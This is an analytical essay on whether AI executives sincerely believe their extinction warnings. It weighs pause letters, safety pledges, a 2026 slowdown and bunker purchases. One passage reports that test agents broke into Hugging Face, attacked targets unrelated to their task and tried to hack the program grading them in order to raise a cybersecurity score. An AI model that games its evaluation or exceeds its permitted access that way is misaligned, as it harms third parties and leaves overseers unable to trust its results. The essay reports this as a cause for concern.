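Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, fear AI more than almost any builder does and think nobody should build superintelligence. According to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, they contend in their 2025 book that life on Earth will end if OpenAI and its competitors succeed. Mindplex's *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine* (2025), a hostile review, reports that they call the contest a "suicide race" rather than an arms race. If they are right, it makes no difference who wins, whereas the builders' argument works only if the careful company's AI would be substantially safer than the careless one's.

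Anthropic's own plans allow for "pessimistic scenarios" in which nobody can make very advanced AI safe. It said in 2023 that its role would then be to gather evidence of this and warn the world. In a nearly pessimistic scenario, it might support halting AI progress while safety research continued. It also said that it should act as though it might be in such a scenario unless it had enough evidence otherwise. Yudkowsky and Soares think we are in a pessimistic scenario and want governments to stop the work worldwide. The campaign group PauseAI wants a treaty to pause it. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, called in 2025 for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it.

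People who want a halt also argue that each new company creates the race it uses as an excuse. OpenAI's founders wanted a counterweight to Google. Former OpenAI employees started Anthropic in 2021, and Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, started xAI two years later. Anthropic says its founding team had earlier led the work on GPT-3, which it calls arguably the first modern large language model. The founders may have been right to distrust the existing companies, but every company they started gave those companies another competitor to worry about.

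Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who shares the fear of extinction, makes this charge directly against Amodei. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he argues that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He considers this a bad trade-off because he thinks even Anthropic's standards are "woefully inadequate", and he says a company could set an example from second place. According to a summary of *What could be more topical on the EAF than the theory of change and ethics of Anthropic PBC?*, a critique of the company, Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that it would do roughly that by releasing only "second-best" models, but it then released models it described as advancing the frontier.

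The argument also faces a moral objection older than AI. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who is offered a job in a chemical and biological weapons laboratory. George hates the work, but if he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the post. Williams thought that comparing only the results left out the important fact that George himself would be doing the work. Without limits, "someone else would" also excuses selling weapons to anyone who could buy them elsewhere. George could at least say that he would work more slowly than his replacement, which a company that leads its field can hardly claim.

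The excuse also fails when everyone uses it. In the two-team race, each team can truthfully say that if it stops, the other will build AI. But if both stopped, neither statement would be true.

### The builders' reply and the evidence that would settle it

The builders can accept that last point. They say the problem is collective and needs a collective solution, which is why some of them asked governments in 2026 to help slow everyone down. They can also deny that their argument excuses any conduct at all, because it only justifies a person who does less harm than their replacement would. Amodei claims that Anthropic meets this condition because the overall risk is lower than it would have been if the company had never existed. Evidence can make that claim more or less likely.

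One test of the builders' argument is whether competitors adopted safer practices because of Anthropic. In a self-assessment published with its 2026 policy, Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its first one. The timing supports the claim that Anthropic influenced them, but the British government had also asked leading companies to publish safety policies before the Bletchley summit in November 2023. Anthropic admits that it mostly failed to create the agreement about risks it had hoped for, because tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Better evidence of its influence would be a costly precaution that a competitor adopted only after Anthropic had invented it or made it cheaper.

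Anthropic's effect on the race also depends on how its money, staff and chips would otherwise have been used. If chipmakers were already selling all they could make, a new company would mostly take chips from its competitors and add little to the total. That would weaken, but not fully answer, the charge that Anthropic sped up AI development. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, 2026) found that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more companies shifts those resources towards speed. If investors and chipmakers expanded to meet the new demand, Anthropic would also have added to the race by increasing the total resources.

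The most direct evidence is how competitors react when one company holds back. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the boom began anyway. This supports the claim that one company's restraint achieves little, but the "someone else" was OpenAI, which was founded on much the same argument. Two recent cases could provide more evidence. *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026) reports a pause in parts of OpenAI's development, and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes a training delay. If competitors speed up to take advantage, stopping alone is as futile as the builders say, but if they slow down too, the builders had more power to stop the race than they claimed.

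The builders' argument is somewhat weak here because it depends on competitors following Anthropic's good example without responding much to its speed. Companies that copy a safety policy within months will surely respond to a better model too.

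## Whether the builders believe their warnings and have accepted costs for them

"Someone else would build it" is an excuse only for people who really fear what others would build. Many critics doubt that the heads of AI companies have this fear. What these executives said before they could profit from saying it is some evidence of whether they do, but what they have given up since is better evidence.

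### What they wrote before the boom

In February 2015, ten months before he helped found OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In a second post he asked governments to regulate it. At the time, Altman ran Y Combinator, a firm that invests in startups, and had no AI company to protect from competitors. The capture argument may describe how he later used his warnings, but it doesn't easily explain why he started making them.

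Other founders also took up AI risk early. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, told an interviewer in 2011 that AI was his "number one risk for this century", three years before Google bought the company. Elon Musk gave $10 million to research on AI safety in January 2015. Amodei says he was working on AI's risks by 2016, five years before Anthropic existed. They may still have acted partly out of self-interest, since Legg already had a company to fund, and warning that a technology could end the world implies that it will be powerful. But in those years such a warning was more likely to hurt someone's credibility than to attract customers.

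Private messages are usually better evidence of belief than blog posts. Musk's 2024 lawsuit, which accused OpenAI of betraying its charitable purpose, made many of the founders' emails public. On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. Altman was making the builders' main argument before OpenAI existed, so he didn't invent it later to justify the company's success. But he was writing to a billionaire who was famous for fearing AI and whose support he wanted, so the email may also have been a sales pitch.

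Later exhibits show that the founders worried about each other as well as about AI. In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, two of OpenAI's founders, objected in an email that the structure Musk wanted could give him absolute control over AGI. In the same email they asked Altman whether AGI was truly his primary motivation. Brockman's notes from that year include the question "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He wrote this in a private diary, so it is good evidence that he wanted to be rich. It isn't evidence that he didn't fear AI, and which motive was stronger matters only when the two conflict.

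These documents can't show what anyone believes now. When Altman called AI the greatest threat to humanity in 2015, he wasn't putting a business at risk. By July 2026 he was "a leading proponent of AI acceleration", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Someone whose fear fades as their company grows may be sincere both times.

### What researchers and staff believe

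Computer scientists worried about machines taking control long before any company could profit from the worry. Alan Turing predicted it in a 1951 lecture. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of them saw at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Some respondents work for AI companies, and being good at building AI doesn't make anyone good at forecasting its effects. Still, the survey makes it very hard to argue that executives invented the fear, though it doesn't show whether they share it.

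People who resign over the danger give up money, which makes their belief more credible. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected the refusal to cost him shares worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later backed down, and he kept the shares. Jan Leike, who co-led its research on controlling superintelligence, left a month after Kokotajlo and complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He then joined Anthropic, so his resignation is stronger evidence that he distrusted OpenAI than that he thought nobody should build AI.

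Jacob Coxon spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he had considered more cautious. In September 2026 he left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", as The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reported. He also wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He was well placed to know his colleagues' views, but much less so to know Altman's or Amodei's.

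Some people who work on AI have stopped saving for retirement. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told The Atlantic in August 2025 that he had done so because he didn't expect the world to be around. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, expected that by the time he retired everything would be automated, "if we're around". People who stop saving will suffer for it if their prediction is wrong, so they are taking a real risk. But Hendrycks's answer shows that the prediction can be of abundance as well as extinction. In January 2026, Musk advised people not to worry about saving for retirement because he expected AI to make everyone so well off that it wouldn't matter. Soares and Hendrycks run organisations that warn about AI, not companies that build it.

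Executives have a reason to sound worried about AI even if they aren't. Leading researchers are scarce and many of them are frightened, so a chief executive who dismissed the danger would find it harder to hire them. But pretending is risky, because if the company announces a precaution but doesn't take it, employees who believe in the danger are likely to notice and publicise this.

### How costly an action has to be

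The economist Michael Spence showed in "Job Market Signaling" (1973) that a degree gives employers evidence of an applicant's ability only if less able people would not find it worth getting. Likewise, a builder's restraint is evidence of sincerity only if a cynic would not have found it worthwhile.

Suppose that an act of restraint costs a builder C. It also brings a benefit B, because staff, customers and lawmakers like a company that looks responsible. Finally, it reduces the danger by an amount that is worth R to someone who fears it and nothing to someone who doesn't. A cynic acts when B is greater than C, and a sincere builder when B + R is greater than C. The act therefore separates them only when

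B < C < B + R.

If B is 5 and R is 3, both kinds of builder will accept a cost of 4, only the sincere one will accept a cost of 7, and neither will accept a cost of 10.

If competitors would carry on regardless, a company that stops alone barely reduces the danger. Even a terrified executive then has little reason to give up much, and behaves almost exactly like one who doesn't believe the warnings. Refusing to stop alone is therefore weak evidence of bad faith. A better test is whether a company takes steps that reduce the danger whatever its competitors do, such as paying for safety research that anyone can use.

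The size of the sacrifice also matters as evidence of sincerity. The table shows how far a reader should change their mind if they start out thinking that an executive is equally likely to be sincere or cynical. It uses invented percentages for how likely each kind of executive is to act.

| Action | Sincere executives who would do it | Cynics who would do it | Chance of sincerity if the executive does it | Chance of sincerity if not |
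|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing a statement | 90% | 80% | 53% | 33% |
| Keeping a fairly expensive promise | 60% | 30% | 67% | 36% |
| Giving up a large part of the business | 20% | 2% | 91% | 45% |

A very large sacrifice is strong evidence that AI builders believe their warnings, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that they don't, because hardly anyone would make such a sacrifice, even if sincere. Signing a public warning about AI risk is almost no evidence of sincerity, though refusing to sign is some evidence against it.

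### Three promises from 2023

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every laboratory to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Musk signed it. He had incorporated xAI in Nevada on 9 March. He announced the company in July and released its first chatbot, Grok, in November.

Musk technically didn't break the terms of the letter, because the first Grok was weaker than GPT-4. But the pause would have helped him, since a ban on training anything stronger than GPT-4 would have let a newcomer catch up with OpenAI. He later said he had known the letter would be futile and had wanted to put his recommendation on record. He may well have been sincere, having warned about AI for years, but his signature doesn't establish that, because someone who only wanted to catch up with OpenAI would have signed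 too.

In July 2023 OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would use 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to learn how to control AI much smarter than people. The promise didn't cover computing power secured later, so if OpenAI's total quadrupled, the promised amount would be only 5% of the new total. Fortune reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had never given the team doing this work anything close to the promised amount and had repeatedly turned down its requests for more. By then the team's two leaders, Sutskever and Leike, had resigned, and OpenAI had disbanded the team.

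This broken promise is more damaging than a refusal to pause because OpenAI itself chose how much to commit, and research on controlling AI would have reduced the danger even if every competitor had raced ahead. If OpenAI replied that it needed the chips to stay in the lead, and that only a leader has influence, the same argument would justify cutting almost any safety budget.

In September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became dangerous faster than it could protect people from them. The policy sorted models into safety levels, loosely modeled on those that biology laboratories use for dangerous germs. Anthropic kept part of the policy at some expense. In May 2025 it could not rule out that a new model, Claude Opus 4, would help someone make a biological weapon, so it released the model with stricter filters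 and security than it had used before. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment to pause.

A promise to stop in dangerous circumstances requires no sacrifice until those circumstances arrive. In 2023, Anthropic's promise gave it a good reputation and applied to models that didn't yet exist, and Anthropic withdrew it as such models came closer. A cynical company would have done the same, but so might a sincere one that had come to believe its competitors would not stop, which was the reason Anthropic gave. The withdrawal is therefore weak evidence about motive, but it does mean that nobody should treat a voluntary pledge of this kind as a constraint.

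### The call to slow down in September 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Axios, and Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks. Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own, one of them during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute.

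These pauses are poor evidence of sincerity, because a company whose software has just broken into somebody else's computers needs to find out why, whether or not its leaders believe AI could cause human extinction. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who now runs a nonprofit that works on AI standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step. He wanted slowdowns that outsiders could predict and verify, rather than "ad hoc decisions".

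In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies also signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the letter that Ezra Klein later raised with Jensen Huang. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI research, but did not ask their employers to slow down first. The signers included Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter within hours, but doing so required no sacrifice from either company until a government acted on it.

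Amodei published his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September, four days after Coxon's accusation. He gave two reasons for wanting a slower pace. The first was that AI had been improving drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was his alarm at the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Those agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

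He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, whatever others did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Amodei noted that some agreements of this kind would be legally difficult without the government's help.
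3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, while recognising how hard it would be to verify.

His rivals agreed quickly. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the whole sequence took nine hours. Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared, Altman agreed an hour and a half later, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called it "the right path forward" that evening. Berkowitz also noted that the four had not yet agreed on what "slow" meant.

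Altman told Fortune that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Postponing a sale that might have raised a great deal of money could be a real sacrifice, but companies also postpone share sales for other reasons, such as expecting a better price later, and an executive will naturally give the most creditable reason. Altman also said he would accept outside oversight similar to Anthropic's, according to The Times of Israel.

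David Sacks, who had accused Anthropic of fear-mongering the year before, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". This test isn't quite fair, because a sincere company may think that slowing down alone is useless. But it is better than most, since Amodei had said that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, and someone who believes that should be willing to give something up for a short delay.

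In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares. A slowdown that applies to everyone preserves the companies' current ranking, which suits whoever is ahead. Anthropic therefore had less to lose from Amodei's proposal than a company in third place would have had. Karpf thought the industry should not police itself even if Amodei's concern was genuine.

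### Faster development and a six-week delay

Anthropic kept its promise to give evaluators access, and the first results were awkward for the company. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff between mid-August and late October. METR's main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and the researchers believed that much of the gain came from AI itself (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

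The speed-up does not by itself show hypocrisy, because it is what Amodei said had alarmed him, and much of the period METR studied came before or just after his essay. Anthropic had also invited the researchers in and let them publish an embarrassing conclusion two weeks before its shares went on sale. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence that the researchers had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster. Anthropic would have reason to withhold such information whether it feared a race or wanted to win one.

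On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company would use the time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) adds that he promised a longer delay if he was not satisfied by January. The delay was a small version of what Sacks had dared the company to do, and it is better evidence of sincerity than the summer pauses because no incident had forced it.

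Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a group that models how quickly AI could advance, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or 5% to 7% of the six weeks (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thought the model slightly underestimated the effect. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so its staff can improve their methods and existing models, and start the delayed run with better ideas.

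The estimate matters for judging motive as well as safety. If six weeks without pretraining set Anthropic's abilities back by only a few days, it gave up only a few days of its lead in research. It may have lost more in sales if a new product reaches customers weeks late. But the sacrifice was probably much smaller than Amodei's comparison with the gap between companies suggests, and a cynic might have made it for the good publicity alone. The company's shares rose on the day of the announcement.

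Anthropic did not stop all its research during the six weeks. Even if it had, by METR's finding, the other 46 weeks of the year, at twice the previous year's speed, would still produce as much progress as 92 weeks at the old speed.

A commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, on the forum LessWrong, suggested more cynically that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and been about to spend its computing power on refining them anyway. Outsiders cannot easily rule this out. Another commenter replied that a fake pause would probably bring out a whistleblower, and a third that Anthropic was also doing other expensive things. The best example is in Rojas (2026), *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, which reports that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that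 advance its models to alignment and related work. This move is harder to explain as something Anthropic would have done anyway, and the safety research these employees produce is useful even if no competitor slows down.

In the same essay, Anthropic promised that for 14 days after training any model that advances the state of the art, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable. This promise, which Anthropic called an experiment, could matter more than the delay. Lifland estimated that keeping it up throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wanted a law requiring everyone to wait 60 to 90 days. Lifland's model predicted that this would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by about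 three and a half to five months.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was scathing about the 14 days. He calculated that if six more generations of Claude separate the present from a point of no return, the promise would delay that point by 84 days at most. Häggström thinks that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever competitors do, and he objects that Amodei will accept the longer waits only if they bind everyone. This is a strong moral criticism but a weaker test of whether Amodei believes his own warnings. Amodei thinks the risk can become very small if companies make the right choices, and someone who believes that will see much less reason to stop than Häggström does.

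### Which sacrifices a cynic would have avoided

Anthropic's most expensive act of restraint may have been holding back the first Claude in 2022. Few people noticed at the time, and nobody had heard of the product, so a cynical company would have gained little publicity from the decision. The loss turned out to be enormous, because ChatGPT made OpenAI the household name instead. But a company's sincerity should be judged by what it expected to lose, and Anthropic could not have foreseen this loss, since OpenAI itself did not expect ChatGPT to be so popular.

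Anthropic made a more recent, and certainly deliberate, sacrifice in February 2026, when it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Anthropic gained many admirers, and the Claude app went to the top of Apple's download chart, but few cynical executives would have provoked their own government in the hope of more downloads. The episode shows that Anthropic's leaders will accept serious trouble for a principle. It is only indirect evidence that they believe their warnings about extinction, because the dispute was over how people use AI, not whether AI might escape their control.

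Amodei says that Anthropic has given up revenue or large parts of its lead "at many points" for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz, who follows the company closely, says it sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, and sometimes does not. He adds that outside pressure, which is hard to see, may also have forced some of its choices. His assessment seems about right. The staff transfer, the refusal to the Pentagon and the decision to let METR publish an unwelcome finding are each hard to explain if Amodei thinks the danger is invented. But none of them was large enough to threaten Anthropic's place among the leaders, so they cannot show that he would put safety first if doing so threatened that place.

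The case for Altman's sincerity depends more on what he wrote in 2015 than on what OpenAI has done since. His company failed to deliver the computing power it had promised for safety, and its summer pause followed a breach that would have led almost anyone to pause. The postponed share sale is the best evidence in his favour. Musk has also been warning about AI for a long time, but he has sacrificed the least for his warnings since he founded xAI. He signed a letter that would have helped him catch up, and his three-word post didn't commit him to anything. Hassabis likewise offered only words in September.

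There could soon be better evidence of whether Amodei believes his warnings. He has said he will wait longer to start training if he is still dissatisfied with Anthropic's security or alignment in January. Each further week would hurt Anthropic more than the last, as competitors released better models and Anthropic ran out of useful work to do without a new one of its own. Someone who was insincere about the risks would therefore start training on time, so a longer wait would suggest that he believes what he says.

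## Bunkers, space companies and other private protections

The escape argument depends on the claim that executives who fear a catastrophe spend money on surviving it as well as on preventing it. Critics usually support this claim with the same few examples: some remote estates, a remark about a bunker and Elon Musk's plans for Mars. Most of these examples are real, but few of the expensive ones have much to do with AI.

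### Who owns what, and why they bought it

Critics most often cite Sam Altman's emergency supplies. In a 2016 profile by Tad Friend in The New Yorker, Altman listed guns, gold, potassium iodide, antibiotics, batteries, water, Israeli gas masks and land in Big Sur, on the Californian coast, that he could fly to. *Numerous Billionaires Preparing for End of Society* (Dupré, 2025) presents all this as preparation for "AI-inflicted armageddon". In the profile, however, Altman described three disasters that came up when his friends talked about the end of the world: an engineered virus, a nuclear war over scarce resources and an attack by AI.

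The supplies suit the first two much better than the third. Potassium iodide stops the thyroid gland from absorbing radioactive iodine, antibiotics treat infections, and guns and gold might be useful if the police and the banks stopped working. None of these supplies would stop an AI, and Altman seems to agree, since he told a Wall Street Journal conference in October 2023 that such preparations would not help if AGI went wrong.

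Altman's plan for a pandemic was to fly to New Zealand with Peter Thiel, who had become a citizen in 2011 after spending 12 days there. Thiel bought 193 hectares near the town of Wanaka in 2015, according to 聂风's *一边造AI，一边挖地堡，硅谷精英们在怕什么* (2026). He later applied to build a lodge there for up to 24 guests. In August 2022, commissioners acting for the local council refused permission because the buildings would spoil the landscape. Dupré writes that Thiel intends to flee to New Zealand if society collapses, and his friend Altman's plan makes that believable. But a guest lodge seems poorly suited to hiding, and no public evidence connects the purchase with AI.

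Mark Zuckerberg's shelter is on the Hawaiian island of Kauai. Wired examined planning documents in 2023 and found an underground space of about 5,000 square feet, with its own energy and food supplies, a tunnel to the houses and an escape hatch. According to 聂风, the whole estate, including the land, had cost more than $270 million, and Zuckerberg has since enlarged his holdings on the island to more than 2,300 acres. He told Bloomberg that the underground space was just a "little shelter" and compared it to a basement.

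Zuckerberg is an awkward example for the escape argument. He owns the best-known shelter in the industry, supposedly because of warnings about AI, but he appears to be one of the AI builders least worried about extinction. He called doomsday talk about AI "pretty irresponsible" in 2017, and none of Meta's leaders signed the 2023 extinction statement.

The $270 million is also only a little over 0.1% of Zuckerberg's fortune of roughly $200 billion. The same share of the median American household's wealth, about $193,000, would be $260, which might buy some smoke alarms and tinned food. Someone can sensibly spend that share of their wealth preparing for a disaster they think very unlikely. It is also far below the 20% of their assets that Douglas Rushkoff estimates the very rich put into a "Plan B", and most of the money went on a ranch that Zuckerberg can enjoy now.

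The most quoted estimate of how common such purchases are comes from Reid Hoffman, the LinkedIn co-founder, who guessed in 2017 that more than half of Silicon Valley's billionaires had bought some "apocalypse insurance", such as a hideaway. He was estimating from people he knew, and his figure might include second homes in pleasant places. The New Yorker article that quoted him, by Evan Osnos, also contains the best evidence that AI influenced some early preparations. Osnos found that many of the people preparing feared a public backlash against Silicon Valley as AI took away jobs.

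That fear fits the escape argument well, because the people causing the unemployment would also have somewhere to escape to. One of Osnos's examples was Antonio García Martínez, a former Facebook product manager who had bought woodland on an island and equipped it with generators, solar panels and ammunition. He was preparing for the breakdown of society, which someone on an island could conceivably survive.

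In the summer of 2023, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told a group of new researchers, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI." Karen Hao, who reported the remark in *Empire of AI*, explains that he expected governments to want AGI so badly, once OpenAI had made it, that its core scientists would need protection. Entry would be optional. Nobody is known to have built the bunker, and Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024.

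| Person | Protection and date | Reported cost | Stated purpose | Was AI a reason? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | Supplies and land in Big Sur, by 2016 | Not public | Surviving a disaster; his friends discussed a virus, nuclear war and AI | One of several |
| Thiel | New Zealand land, 2015; council refused the lodge in 2022 | NZ$13.5 million for the land | A lodge for guests | No evidence |
| Zuckerberg | Underground shelter on Kauai, under construction by 2023 | Over $270 million for the whole estate | A "little shelter" | No evidence |
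| García Martínez | Island woodland and supplies, by 2017 | Not public | Social breakdown | Indirectly at most |
| Sutskever | Proposed bunker, 2023 | None known | Protecting AGI scientists | Yes |

Thiel, Altman and García Martínez made their preparations years before ChatGPT, and Zuckerberg began buying land on Kauai in 2014. This timing makes it hard to read the estates as a response to the recent AI race. AI could still have been a motive, since Altman was already writing about its dangers in 2015.

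### What Anthropic's employees discussed

In September 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that some people at Anthropic had talked about buying remote land in the United States in case AI went wrong. The story spread quickly, and its details changed. The Korea Daily's *AI developers resigning* (2026) describes employees who are now scouting for properties and have stickers on their laptops that read "There is no going back to normal". Its headline goes further, claiming that tech workers are buying bunkers. Vesti.az (2026), an Azerbaijani news site, reports that the discussions took place in the company's early days and did not lead to a purchase. DoNews' *Anthropic员工秘密筹划AI失控避难预案* (2026) describes employees planning hidden shelters, but the page carries a notice that an AI model wrote it.

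The dates may differ because of translation. 聂风 says some of Anthropic's early employees are currently considering the plans, and "early employees" could easily have become "early days" in translation into Russian, or the other way round. No version names a buyer, a plot of land or a price.

The story is good evidence that some people at Anthropic see the danger as a threat to themselves, but it is weak evidence about Dario Amodei and doesn't establish that anyone there works faster because of a refuge. The company's early employees own shares worth a great deal, so most of them could afford a farm in Montana. If they have talked about buying one for years and haven't, they presumably doubt that it would help.

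The clearest case of someone building a shelter because of AI is a researcher trying to prevent an AI disaster. 不懂经's *他们不交社保了，还准备把储蓄都花光* (2026) contains a Chinese translation of a Business Insider article in which Rob Price interviewed "Henry", who works at a small AI safety laboratory near San Francisco. Henry thought AI had about a 50% chance of threatening humanity's survival within a few years. He gave a third of his income to AI safety charities and had sworn off dating to concentrate on his work. He was also planning a home-made shelter against engineered germs, stocked with three years of food, for less than $10,000. He later turned to buying land in California for something more permanent.

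Economists would say that Henry was buying both prevention and insurance. The escape argument assumes that insurance tends to replace prevention, but in his case it did not. However, Henry does not run an AI company, so he did not stand to profit from developing AI faster.

Like Nate Soares, some people closer to the technology have made themselves less secure by giving up on savings. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, said on a podcast that he had stopped saving for retirement because he found it hard to imagine the world he would live in at 60. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI over safety concerns, told Price that he planned to have less money every year.

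### Which disasters a shelter would survive

A remote estate would probably be most useful in a period of unrest. Its owner needs stored food, a private supply of water and power, and distance from cities. Money can buy all of these, but the investors who questioned Rushkoff had realised that it can't buy the loyalty of guards. Pollen quotes J.C. Cole, who runs a fortified farming project and gave Rushkoff a tour, as less concerned about armed gangs than about a woman at the end of the driveway, holding a baby and asking for food, which is harder to plan for.

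Isolation can also work against a pandemic if it starts in time. During the 1918 influenza, the governor of American Samoa let ships' passengers ashore only after quarantine, and nobody there died of the disease. In neighbouring Western Samoa, which let an infected ship land, it killed more than a fifth of the population. In a 2020 paper, Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson ranked island nations as refuges from an extreme pandemic, with Australia first, followed by New Zealand and Iceland.

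In March 2020, New Zealand closed its border to nearly everyone except citizens and residents. Thiel's New Zealand passport would have been more useful to him that month than his land there. A private estate in New Zealand is useful in a pandemic mainly because the government protects the whole country, including the five million people who have no bunker.

Henry's shelter would try to do the same job with air filters. A fan pushes filtered air into a tent that is normally used for growing plants. The pressure inside stays slightly higher than outside, so air leaks out through any small gap and germs do not drift in. A high-grade filter lets through at most 3 in 10,000 particles of the size it finds hardest to catch. If a second filter behind it works equally well, the two together let through

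0.0003 × 0.0003 = 0.00000009,

or about 9 particles in 100 million. The filters are therefore unlikely to be the weak point. The power supply, the waste, a torn seam and the day when somebody has to go outside are all more worrying.

Long stays are harder still. In 1991 eight people sealed themselves inside Biosphere 2, a glass-covered artificial ecosystem in Arizona. Microbes in the soil used up oxygen faster than the plants replaced it, and the level fell from 21% to about 14% before the managers pumped in more, which nobody could have done after a catastrophe. A bunker that has to stay closed faces the same problem, unlike Henry's tent, which takes in outside air.

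All of these protections look close to useless against a hostile superintelligence. It would have no reason to give up after a few years, and it would have little difficulty finding the shelters. Wired found Zuckerberg's by reading planning documents. A bunker might give its owner a little more time, or let them survive an AI that had taken control without trying to kill everyone, but the owner would eventually come out into a world that the AI ran.

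| Protection | Civil unrest | Engineered pandemic | Hostile superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guns, gold and stored food | Some help until supplies run out | Some help if the owner avoids all contact | None |
| New Zealand estate and passport | Good, while New Zealand stays orderly | Good, if the border closes in time | None |
| Underground shelter on Kauai | Good, if the guards stay loyal | Depends on the air supply | A short delay at best |
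| Filtered tent | Poor | Good while power, food and seals last | None |

The escape argument is therefore most plausible for a pandemic, which AI could make more likely and which a shelter might protect against. But this protection also requires the least wealth. Any engineer at an AI company could afford a $10,000 tent, as could many other professionals. If shelters encourage recklessness, the problem would extend well beyond a few billionaires.

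For some people who fear mass unemployment, the best protection is money. Several of Price's interviewees thought they had only a few years to get rich before AI made human mental work nearly worthless. Haroon Choudery, who runs an AI startup and whose father drove a taxi after the family emigrated from Pakistan, saw this as his last chance to build wealth for his children. A cryptocurrency writer called Redphone feared that families who missed it would become peasants under the owners of AI. Working on AI is one of the fastest ways to get rich, so people who seek this protection have a more direct reason to hurry than those who rely on bunkers.

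### Mars as a backup

Elon Musk set out his case for Mars in a 2016 talk, which the journal New Space published the next year as "Making Humans a Multi-Planetary Species". He argued that if humanity stays on one planet, some disaster will eventually end it, and that a second self-sustaining civilisation would prevent this. He thought Mars would need about a million people, which would take 40 to 100 years from the first voyage. His usual test of success is whether the settlement would survive if the ships from Earth stopped coming.

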